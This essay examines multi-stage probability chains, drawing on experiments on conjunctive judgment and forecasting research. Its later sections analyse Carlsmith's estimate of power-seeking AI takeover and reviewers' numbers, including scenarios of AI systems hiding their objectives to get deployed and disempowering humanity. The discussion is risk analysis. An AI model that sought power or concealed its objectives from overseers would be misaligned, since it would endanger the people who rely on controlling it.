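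The same arithmetic applies to a chain of conditions for survival, since each thing that must go right is another way to fail. Soares, who has published a long list of such conditions, concedes that they are correlated. They depend heavily on how competent humanity is, so survival is more likely than the product of their separate probabilities. He says that adding more problems to the list cannot push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about that competence. He remains pessimistic because he thinks he is unlikely to be wrong, but that is a judgment about people and institutions, and counting conditions cannot support it.

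### What happens when a stage fails

A commenter on *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* points out that any yes-or-no outcome can be written as a set of alternative chains or as a chain of conditions that each have alternatives, so logic alone doesn't favor either framing. The framings give different answers when forecasters make different assumptions about what happens when a stage fails. The default outcome in those cases is survival in Carlsmith's product and catastrophe in Soares's example.

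The assumption can be replaced with an estimate. Suppose survival is certain if Soares's three conditions hold and has probability s if they don't. Then

P(survival) = 0.225 + 0.775 × s

If s is zero, the chance of survival is 22.5 percent. If s is 20 percent, it is 38 percent, and if s is 50 percent, it is 61 percent. For this chain to agree with Carlsmith's 5 percent risk, s would have to be about 94 percent. The same correction applies to his own chain. If c is the chance of catastrophe when at least one of his premises is false, the total risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × c. Adding one or two percentage points for other routes means c is between 1 and 2 percent. To reach the 77.5 percent risk that the survival chain gives when s is zero, c would have to be about 76 percent.

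*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) shows that this assumption matters much more than the choice of words. Cappelen and colleagues organize the question around four ways to survive: AI never becomes extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. They argue that this puts the burden of proof on optimists. But in their model any one of the four is enough for survival, so they still calculate the risk of catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities that each fails. If each has a 50 percent chance of failing, the risk is 6.25 percent.

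Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, doubts that one success is enough. Some risks build up gradually, as when banks reduce their reserves for years until a shock brings many of them down. AI might weaken political, economic and military systems in a similar way, and that danger might remain even if AI's technical progress stopped.

The right default can also differ from one stage to the next. If AI never disempowers humanity, then by definition humanity has avoided the kind of catastrophe Carlsmith describes. If the incentives to build dangerous systems are weak, the risk falls, but a few people may build them anyway. If the necessary technology doesn't arrive by 2070, humanity avoids the catastrophe until then but may face the same danger in 2075.

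## Experiments on breaking a judgment into parts

Yudkowsky objects to chains partly because he expects people who split an outcome into stages to make it look too improbable. Psychologists have studied judgments about combined events since the early 1970s. Their best-known finding, that people tend to overestimate how likely a series of events is, seems to contradict this expectation.

### Stories that seem too likely

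In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. The choices indicated that people judge a series by the probability of its components, so they overestimate the chance that all the events happen. Suppose 90 percent of the balls in a bag are red and you put each ball back after drawing it. The chance of seven reds in a row is 48 percent, but someone whose judgment stays close to 90 percent will prefer this bet to a coin toss. The same bias makes people underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events happens. If 10 percent of the balls are red, the chance of at least one red in seven draws is 52 percent, but it feels much lower.

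In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) gave participants more experience with the separate events. The participants' estimates of the probability that the events would occur together then followed the correct values more closely, but were still too high.

People also commit the conjunction fallacy, rating two things together as more probable than one of them alone. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports it in many groups. The paper's most famous case is Linda, described as outspoken, bright and concerned with social justice.

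| Who took part | What they judged | Share who made the error |
|---|---|---|
| 142 undergraduates | Whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement | 85% |
| 103 physicians | Whether a patient is more likely to have an unusual symptom, or that symptom together with a typical one | 91% on average |
| 93 people who answered a newspaper advertisement | Whether Björn Borg, if he reached the 1981 Wimbledon final, was more likely to lose the first set, or to lose it and win the match | 72% |
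| 115 undergraduates | Whether a randomly chosen man is more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55 | 58% |

Training in statistics reduced the error but did not eliminate it. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 percent still rated "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller".

Two of the experiments concerned forecasts. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that this suspension would also occur. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14 percent for the suspension and 0.47 percent for both events. In a similar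 test, 245 students estimated the probability of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2 percent, and the probability of a California earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1 percent.

Tversky and Kahneman think people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are. Suppose an invasion has a probability of 2 percent and would lead to a suspension 20 percent of the time. The probability of both is 0.4 percent, but a reader of the story thinks mainly about the 20 percent. A chain guards against this particular mistake because the forecaster enters 20 percent as the probability of the second stage and then has to multiply it by the 2 percent.

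The two averages in the Istanbul result are inconsistent, but that doesn't show that 0.47 percent was too high. The 0.14 percent may have been too low, because forecasters who were asked only about a suspension may not have considered that an invasion could lead to one. Relations were not suspended in 1983, but both probabilities were so low that this is almost no evidence about which group was closer.

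The error rate also varies widely, from 80 percent or more for some events to very low for others (Costello and Watts 2017, *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*). When Tversky and Kahneman called Linda only "a 31-year-old woman", almost everybody ranked the statements correctly. When they asked about one man's heart attack and a different man's age, the error rate fell from 58 to 29 percent. People are most likely to make the error when the details fit together into a plausible story, as they usually do in a scenario about a new technology.

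### Why the product can still be too low

People in these experiments judged the whole event directly, whereas someone who builds a chain multiplies estimates for its stages. The chain's result therefore depends on those estimates, which can be too cautious.

A single kind of error could produce both results. Costello and Watts propose that people reason roughly according to probability theory, but with random noise. In a simple version, a person estimates a probability by recalling similar cases and counting how many turned out a certain way, and misreads a fraction d of them. If the true probability is P, the average estimate is

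P × (1 − d) + (1 − P) × d

The first term is the successes that the person reads correctly, and the second is the failures they mistake for successes. If d is 10 percent, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.82, and a true probability of 0.12 becomes 0.20. The noise moves probabilities toward 0.5. The next table applies this to chains in which every stage has a true probability of 0.9 given the earlier ones.

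| Number of stages | True probability of the whole | Direct estimate | Product of the stage estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53% | 53% | 30% |
| 12 | 28% | 33% | 9% |
| 20 | 12% | 20% | 2% |

With 20 stages, the direct estimate is over one and a half times the true probability, and the product is less than a sixth of it. The error enters the direct estimate once and the product 20 times. Bar-Hillel and Yudkowsky can both be right because they are talking about different procedures.

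The product is less accurate when the estimates are noisier. If d is 2 percent, the product for 20 stages is 8.5 percent, which is reasonably close to 12 percent. Tversky and Kahneman didn't ask their forecasters in Istanbul for the probability of an invasion and the probability of a suspension given an invasion, so we can't tell whether multiplying the two would have improved the forecasts.

### Causes missing from the list

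A fault tree is a diagram of the ways in which something can go wrong. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one to test whether people notice what a list leaves out. The tree showed why a car might fail to start, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and mischief, plus one for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of 100 starting failures each branch would account for. Some saw a tree with three of the named branches removed.

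Anyone who noticed the missing branches should have moved the share for those branches into "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that people moved very little of it. The correct shares in the table come from 93 ordinary participants and 13 professional mechanics who saw the full tree.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Correct share |
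|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14% | 47% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 23% | 61% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 22% | 44% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive to missing branches as the students, but their figures suggest the mechanics did a little better than that. With the same branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41 percent of the missing share into "other", while the students moved only 16 percent. The groups were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they too failed to adjust completely.

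In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. A forecaster who lists a technology's obstacles and then allows for "anything else" is likely to underestimate risk in the same way. Suppose the obstacles missing from the list have a 40 percent chance of stopping solar paint. A forecaster who notices 16 percent of that risk, the same share as the students, will put the last stage at 0.94 when it should be 0.6, making the whole forecast more than 50 percent too high. Even with the mechanics' 41 percent, it would be about 40 percent too high. If the forecaster lists routes to success instead, overlooking the missing ones makes the forecast too low.

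The experimenters compared groups with one another, not with repair records, so their results do not show that the full tree was accurate. They also found that participants judged a branch more important when it was split into two, much as a factor listed twice counts double on a scorecard.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such results by assuming that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain support, which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. If s(A) is the support for A, the judged probability that A is true rather than B is

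s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

By this formula, the judged probabilities of two opposite descriptions add up to 1. But a broad description usually has less support than its parts have in total, so naming the parts raises the judged probability. Suppose "solar paint fails" has a support of 6 and "solar paint succeeds" has 4, which makes the judged probability of success 40 percent. If the forecaster replaces "fails" with failure through weather, cost or regulation, each with a support of 3, the total support for failure rises to 9 and the probability of success drops to 4/13, or 31 percent. If the forecaster instead leaves failure whole and names two routes to success, each with a support of 3, the probability of success rises to 50 percent.

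Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on 59 hospital physicians at Stanford. They told the physicians about a young woman with abdominal pain and asked half of them for the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half received a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. Physicians with the short list gave "none of the above" 50 percent, while those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69 percent. The longer list alone lowered the probability of gastroenteritis from 31 to 16 percent.

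It is hard to say which group was more accurate, because the long list may have reminded physicians of diseases they would otherwise have wrongly overlooked. In another, less ambiguous experiment, Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician judged only one of four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Average estimate | Scaled to total 100% |
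|---|---|---|
| Dies in the hospital | 14% | 9% |
| Leaves the hospital but dies within a year | 26% | 16% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% | 34% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% | 42% |

Only one of these outcomes could happen to the man, but the estimates add up to 164 percent. All four were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. This time the physicians can't have forgotten the alternatives, because a patient who doesn't live ten years must obviously die sooner. They gave more attention to the outcome they were asked about. The last column divides each estimate by 1.64, which at least makes them add up to 100 percent.

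The excess appears when there are more than two possibilities and the question names only one of them. When 149 medical students judged either the chance that the man would survive his hospital stay or the chance that he would die during it, the average answers were 78 and 21 percent, which add up to almost exactly 100. The effect can also influence decisions. In another case, 32 percent of medical students recommended a brain scan after reading a list of five possible diagnoses, compared with 20 percent of those who read only the mildest.

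This supports Yudkowsky's suspicion of skeptics who add stages. Each stage in a chain is a possible point of failure, and listing more of them makes failure seem more likely even before anyone multiplies the probabilities. It equally supports suspicion of people who list many routes to a disaster and estimate each one separately. The Tel Aviv physicians made this mistake when they judged a patient's possible outcomes. A forecaster who adds up routes can catch it by also estimating the probability that none of them happens and checking that the total is 100 percent.

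The same steps can make an outcome seem more or less likely, depending on how a forecaster presents them. If the forecaster presents a laboratory success, a factory and a large order as a story of how solar paint comes to dominate the market, the conjunction experiments suggest that readers will find that ending more likely. Support theory suggests that readers will find it less likely if the forecaster presents the steps as three places where the project could fail.

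A standard discount can't correct for this effect, which sometimes reverses. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues report experiments in which the probabilities of separate possibilities added up to more than 100% in some cases and less in others. Support theory doesn't allow for either result when there are only two possibilities, so they extended the theory.

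### Quantities are easier to split than probabilities

The experiments so far show that splitting up a question changes people's answers, but mostly not whether it makes them more accurate. Researchers have tested accuracy more directly with quantities, such as how many liters of house paint Americans buy in a year. A person can guess the total, or estimate the number of houses, the share repainted each year and the liters used per house, then multiply.

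Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) gave some of their 151 participants whole questions and others the same questions in parts. Those given the parts answered better, especially on subjects they knew little about. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalyzed 15 problems from two earlier studies. Splitting questions improved accuracy on the nine problems whose answers were extreme and very uncertain, but not on the other six. In their own new experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates across 10 problems, and splitting again helped when the quantity was extreme and uncertain. MacGregor's 2001 review of the research therefore recommends splitting only when uncertainty is high.

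The pattern follows from how errors combine. Suppose people's direct guesses about paint sales are typically wrong by a factor of 10, but their guesses about each of the three parts are wrong by a factor of only 2. If the three errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.3 instead of 10. But if people know paint sales to within a factor of 2, splitting the question makes their answer worse.

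This is only partly encouraging for chains, because errors in probabilities cancel less well than errors in quantities. A guess about liters per house can be too high as easily as too low. A stage with a true probability of 0.98 can't be overestimated by more than 0.02, but a cautious forecaster can easily underestimate it by 0.1. In a chain of likely stages, most of the large errors are therefore underestimates. Splitting a problem also helps people estimate paint sales because they have no feeling for billions of liters but do know the smaller numbers. Splitting the success of a new technology into stages often produces questions that are just as unfamiliar as the original.

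A forecaster also needs to know how far to trust an estimate, and people are bad at judging this for quantities. Slovic and colleagues cite experiments in which participants gave ranges that they were 98 percent sure contained the true value. The value fell outside the range 20 to 50 percent of the time, rather than the expected 2 percent. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) tested whether splitting a question into parts helps with this by asking people for probability distributions instead of single guesses. They found that splitting improved neither accuracy nor calibration. So a chain may bring a wild guess closer to the truth without giving the forecaster a better idea of how wrong it could still be.

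### Forecasting tournaments

The Good Judgment Project, which won a US government forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, offers some evidence about probabilities of real events. Its leader, Philip Tetlock, advises forecasters to break seemingly intractable problems into tractable parts. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reviews the data behind such advice. The project gave randomly chosen participants about an hour of training, which improved their accuracy in all four years. Trained forecasters also labeled many of their explanations with the principles they had used. The only principle with a significant positive correlation with accuracy was the use of comparison classes, which means asking how often similar events have happened before.

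Splitting a question was not one of the principles on the list, so this is not evidence against splitting. It does suggest that a forecaster should start with comparable cases. Silver estimated Trump's chances from comparable candidates only after his chain had gone wrong. The tournament's questions also differed from most questions about new technology. They concerned events less than a year away, and the organizers chose them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10 and 90 percent.

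### AI forecasting systems

Language models should make decomposition much easier to test, because researchers can give the same model the same thousand questions with and without sub-questions and compare its accuracy. However, there is little sign that anyone had published a clean test of this kind by late 2026. Most systems that do well combine several techniques, and their overall scores don't show what any one technique contributed.

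*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the strongest forecasting systems of its time. Several AI agents separately search the news and each produces a probability. A supervisor agent runs further searches to resolve disagreements between them, and a statistical correction adjusts the final figure. The system did about as well as superforecasters on ForecastBench, a widely used set of forecasting questions, and slightly worse than the market on 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market. The agents divide up the research, but they don't divide the event into conditions and multiply the probabilities. The experiments measure the effects of searching, combining forecasts and applying the correction. ForecastBench also includes questions about whether several events will all happen, but these test how well a model judges a conjunction, not whether splitting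 it into parts improves the forecast.

Alur and colleagues report that language models hedge toward 0.5, so an event with a true probability of 0.85 may get a forecast of 0.6. Even when an outcome is certain, a model will often answer 0.95 on the grounds that something unexpected might happen. Yudkowsky describes the same habit in people. If a model gave 0.6 to each stage of a six-stage chain when the true probability of each was 0.85, the product would be 4.7 percent instead of 38 percent.

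The hedging is fairly easy to correct in single forecasts. The usual method, Platt scaling, multiplies the log-odds by a constant and may add a second constant, both chosen to fit past questions. With no added constant, a multiplier of about 4.3 turns 0.6 into 0.85 and 0.4 into 0.15, and leaves 0.5 unchanged.

With a chain, the result depends heavily on when the forecaster applies the correction. Correcting each of the six stages before multiplying gives the right answer, 38 percent. Multiplying first gives 4.7 percent, which the correction treats as an underconfident forecast of something very unlikely and pushes down to about 1 in 400,000. A system that has learned to correct its direct forecasts could therefore do much worse if someone added a chain and left the correction at the end. A comparison of the two methods would have to fit the correction separately for each.

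### The missing comparison

No published study seems to compare scorecards and chains on the same long-range technology questions. Equal-weight scorecards have done well in other subjects, and splitting a judgment into parts has done well mainly on quantities that the experimenters could look up. These results don't show which method would have done better in 1990 at forecasting technologies such as electric cars or gene therapy. Asking people to make those forecasts today would not settle the question, because they know what happened.

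Researchers could start with questions that resolve within a few years and randomly assign forecasters to use a scorecard, a chain or a direct estimate. They would need to choose the measure of accuracy carefully. Tournaments commonly use the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecasts and what happened. In the Good Judgment Project's version, lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. If an event has a true probability of 10 percent and a chain gives it 1 percent, the error adds only about 0.016 to the expected score. Random variation could easily hide such a small difference, even though the forecast is ten times too low. Comparing the number of events that happen with the number forecast would reveal the error sooner. Of 100 such events, about ten would happen, while the chain forecasts would add up to one.

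## AI takeover risk estimated as a chain

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Joe Carlsmith wrote in 2021 while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimates the risk of an AI takeover by 2070 as a chain of probabilities. Dozens of people have put their own probabilities into the same chain. Nobody can check these forecasts against the outcome yet, but we can see where people disagree and whether the probabilities they give the stages fit their overall estimates.

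### Carlsmith's six premises

The chain is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans, and it has a reasonably accurate picture of what it could achieve by gaining power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true, and all the probabilities cover the period up to 2070.

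| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
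| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's main doubt about the incentives is that planning and strategic awareness may be less useful than they seem. Companies might get the same work done with collections of specialized systems that have neither.

On alignment, Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, especially with methods that select systems for their behavior without directly controlling their objectives. In practice, a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets. He finds it much harder to judge how difficult that would be, and thinks training a system strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. The premise also requires the dangerous systems to look attractive to deploy. They might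 look attractive because they hide their objectives, but Carlsmith regards this as a fairly specific behavior that people will be watching for. Companies might also deploy a system they know to be risky because it is so profitable.

If all this is true, he thinks a trillion-dollar failure is more likely than not, because some developers will be less careful than others and will put pressure on the rest. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Losing control of the world would be far worse, and people would have strong reasons to respond before it happened, so he gives only 40 percent to the next premise, that the failure would go that far. He admits that he hasn't thought much about the last premise.

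Readers who are certain that APS systems will arrive by 2070 can replace the 65 percent with 100, which raises the product to 7.9 percent. Expecting the systems to arrive soon is also a reason to reconsider the later premises, because people would have less time to work on alignment.

Carlsmith describes his figures as unstable. His high-end figures for the premises multiply to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent without giving new figures for the premises. Fairly small changes to the premises would be enough to produce that increase, since raising the two he had put at 40 percent to 57 percent doubles the product.

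He also had two general doubts. The scenario felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and most of the people he discusses it with are already worried about AI. He tried to allow for these doubts in the probability of each premise. Discounts applied this way compound over six stages, so applying one discount at the end is safer.

The three-stage version in Carlsmith's appendix assigns 65 percent to the technology becoming feasible, 35 percent to alignment being hard and 20 percent to catastrophe, which multiply to 4.6 percent. This is close to the 5.1 percent from his six-premise version, but it doesn't independently confirm that estimate, because he deliberately made the versions consistent and was already used to thinking in six premises.

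### The reviewers' numbers

Twelve reviewers gave their own probabilities. The table shows the ten who followed Carlsmith's stages closely enough for the probabilities to be multiplied together, with the premises in the same order as before.

| Reviewer | Feasible | Incentives | Hard to align | $1 trillion damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
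| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 1.7% | 2% |
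| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Nate Soares, who disagreed with Carlsmith about which stages to use, used only three: 85 percent for the technology, 95 percent for alignment being hard and 95 percent for catastrophe. These multiply to 77 percent, but he put the total risk higher. A second anonymous reviewer put the risk below 0.001 percent but gave no figure for alignment and may have misunderstood the last premise.

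In nine of the ten rows, the product is close to the stated total. This agreement is weak evidence that the stages are right, since most of these reviewers probably got their totals by multiplying. Lifland's figures match exactly, even though he complains in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that a chain for catastrophe may push estimates down. He also puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by any route at 35 to 40 percent, of which the route described by the chain accounts for 30 percentage points.

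Kokotajlo's overall estimate of 65 percent is 21 percentage points above the product of his stage estimates, and he was one of two reviewers who raised the multiple-stage fallacy as an objection. His stage estimates may be too low. If his estimate for the technology stayed at 77 percent, the other five would have to average about 97 percent instead of 89 to reach 65 percent, and people find it hard to make such small adjustments near certainty. Or he may see routes to catastrophe outside the chain. If every route requires APS systems, he would have to expect a catastrophe in about 64 percent of the cases where the systems become feasible but a later premise fails. Both explanations could be partly right, and the numbers alone aren't enough to separate them.

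Soares's estimate is more than three million times Thorstad's. Soares merged several stages, so comparing Thorstad with Kokotajlo, whose product is about two million times Thorstad's, shows the source of the gap more clearly. They almost agree about the technology and about whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. But Kokotajlo's figure is 750 times Thorstad's for hard alignment and 190 times Thorstad's for disempowerment. Together, these two premises account for a factor of about 140,000, and the premises about incentives and a trillion-dollar failure account for most of the rest.

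Thorstad, a philosopher, wanted a stronger argument that capable systems would seek power at all, and he doubted that they could permanently disempower humanity. Soares expects people to respond so incompetently that even a moderately difficult alignment problem would defeat them. Each man's outlook affects his estimates for several stages at once. If Thorstad gave even a 1 percent chance that his general outlook is mistaken and Carlsmith's numbers are right, his total would be at least 0.05 percent, over 2,000 times what he stated. Extremely low products like his are only as reliable as the assumption that the forecaster isn't wrong about several stages for the same reason.

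Reviewers with similar totals can also disagree widely. Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both arrive at 2 percent. Wallace thinks APS systems probably won't be feasible by 2070, but that misaligned ones would very likely do great damage if companies deployed them. The anonymous reviewer expects APS systems to be feasible by then but thinks warnings and corrections will prevent most of the damage. If APS systems became feasible tomorrow, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 20 percent, while the anonymous reviewer's would barely change.

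### Superforecasters and the gap between medians

Open Philanthropy later gave the forecasting company Good Judgment a $231,000 contract to have superforecasters review the report. The superforecasters first worked alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform and made their final forecasts in May 2023.

| Premise | Superforecasters' median | Carlsmith in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 80% | 65% |
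| Incentives | 90% | 80% |
| Hard to align | 58% | 40% |
| $1 trillion damage | 25% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 40% |
| Catastrophe | 40% | 95% |
| Product of the six | 0.2% | 5% |
| Stated overall | 1% | 5% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their first four medians multiply to 10 percent, close to his 14 percent, so they nearly agree with him about the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster caused by power-seeking AI. They disagree with him about what would follow, because they thought that people would almost always contain the problem and that permanent disempowerment would more likely than not fall short of an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards that last judgment as largely a matter of ethics, on which forecasting skill is less relevant. Replacing their 40 percent with his 95 percent on that premise would raise the product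 of all their medians to 0.5 percent.

He became somewhat more skeptical of his own view but did not move far toward their total. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to trust superforecasters on questions so far in the future, where they have less of a track record.

Good Judgment's survey asked about the multiple-stage fallacy by having superforecasters say whether the product of their stage probabilities differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly to a catastrophe in which all six premises hold, and in which direction. This is a good test because it compares each person's product with the same person's direct estimate. When Carlsmith announced the results, he linked to the individual reviews but didn't tally the answers.

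Without a tally, the difference between 0.2 and 1 percent does not establish the fallacy, even though the overall figure is five times the product. The 0.2 percent is the product of six medians, which may come from six different people. The median of a group's products generally differs from the product of its medians, even when everybody multiplies correctly. Here is an example with three forecasters and two stages.

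| Forecaster | First stage | Second stage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 16% |

The stage medians multiply to 4 percent, but the median of the three products is 16 percent. If C had given 80 percent to both stages, the stage medians would multiply to 64 percent, and the median product would still be 16 percent.

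The difference goes the other way among Carlsmith's reviewers. Nine of them gave a figure for every premise. The medians for the premises multiply to 9.6 percent, but the median of the nine overall estimates is 3.5 percent, even though eight of the nine reviewers gave totals roughly equal to the product of their own premise figures. The superforecasters' gap could therefore have arisen without any error in conditioning. The 1 percent figure also isn't based purely on direct estimates. One of the AI experts among the superforecasters gave a total of 0.000009 percent, which is very close to the product of that person's six stage estimates and probably came from multiplying them.

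In a separate question, Good Judgment asked how likely it was that loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI) would destroy humanity or drastically curtail its future by 2200, assuming AGI exists by 2070. The median answer was 6 percent. Unlike the 1 percent estimate, this one assumes AGI arrives, allows another 130 years for the catastrophe, and covers every kind of loss of control, including any that bypass Carlsmith's premises.

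The superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 40 percent chance, so their answers imply about a 2.4 percent chance that it arrives by then and leads to such a catastrophe by 2200. The extra years and routes could easily explain why this is higher than 1 percent. The gap between the group's 40 percent for AGI and 80 percent for APS systems is harder to explain. An APS system needs to excel only at some tasks that bring power, but Carlsmith wonders whether this difference in definition is large enough to justify the gap.

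### Putting a distribution on each premise

A health economist took another approach in an essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that wanted to know whether its estimates of AI risk were wrong. The economist argued that forecasters had paid too little attention to how uncertain each stage was, and applied the method that Sandberg and colleagues used on the Fermi paradox.

The economist surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises, except that they assumed AGI would be invented, set no deadline, and separated an AI that is out of control from one that people deliberately use to do harm. For each of the six questions, a computer then picked a respondent at random and took that person's answer. It multiplied the six answers together and repeated the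 process 5,000 times.

About half of the products were below 3 percent, while about one in twenty was 50 percent or higher. The economist concluded that the risk is probably below 3 percent, and gave 1.6 percent as the best single estimate. Multiplying a typical answer to each question, without distributions, gave 18.7 percent.

The skew is real, and Sandberg and colleagues found the same pattern. One very low answer makes the whole product low, and no high answer can make up for it. But commenters on the essay objected strongly to the conclusion that the risk is 1.6 percent.

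One objection is that the 1.6 percent estimate uses the wrong kind of average. It is the geometric mean of the odds, found by averaging the log-odds of the 5,000 products and converting the result back into a probability. The ordinary mean, about 9.7 percent, is the right figure for an event that can happen only once, as it was in the solar paint example with two uncertain stages. A commenter proved that 1.6 percent is too low if the 5,000 products represent possible worlds. The risk was above 35 percent in 7.6 percent of those worlds, which alone add at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7 percent, to the overall risk.

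The geometric mean of odds has worked well for pooling different people's forecasts of the same event. That supports using it to combine people's overall forecasts or their answers to each question, but not to average 5,000 possible levels of risk. The economist agreed that the choice was debatable and cared more about the distribution than about any average.

The distribution could matter for deciding what to do. Suppose the houses on a street have an average fire risk of 10 percent a year, but the risk is 50 percent in houses wired by one bad electrician and about 1 percent in the others. A homebuyer would benefit greatly from finding out who did the wiring. Similarly, research that showed whether AI was a high or a low risk could save money or prevent a disaster. Without that research, the probability is still the mean of the distribution.

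A more serious problem is that mixing different people's answers treats the stages as unrelated, when a person worried about one stage is often worried about the others. Suppose one respondent gives each of six stages 10 percent and another gives each 99 percent. Their products are one in a million and 94 percent, with a mean of 47 percent. If a computer instead draws each stage's answer from either respondent at random, the mean answer per stage is 0.545, and the mean product is only 0.545 to the sixth power, or 2.6 percent.

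When the economist kept each person's six answers together in the real survey data, the mean rose from 9.7 to about 17.3 percent, and the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6 to about 2.3 percent. Missing answers account for some of the difference, but mixing different respondents' answers seems to have lowered the mean by nearly half.

Whether to keep each respondent's answers together depends on why they are correlated. If the worried respondents have recognized a real common cause, such as companies that give in to competition at every stage, mixing their answers with other people's removes a real connection between the stages. If they are just pessimistic by temperament, the correlation is a shared error and is not evidence of how the stages are related. The survey can't distinguish these cases. The distribution also measures disagreement among 42 people rather than uncertainty about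 the world, so "half the products are below 3 percent" doesn't mean there is a 50 percent chance of living in a low-risk world.

The low estimate depended on a few respondents. When the economist dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6 to about 7 percent. The trimmed figure is not necessarily correct, because some of the very low answers may have been well founded, but the change shows that a few answers can easily determine this kind of average.

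### A dispute over five stages

A more recent dispute concerns the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and estimated the risk at 2.6 percent. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the institute where Soares works, accused the blogger of the multiple-stage fallacy in a long reply.

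The estimate multiplies the chances that each of five ways to avoid catastrophe fails.

| Way to avoid catastrophe | Chance that it works if those above it fail | Risk left over |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| Near misses lead people to shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
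| They turn out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

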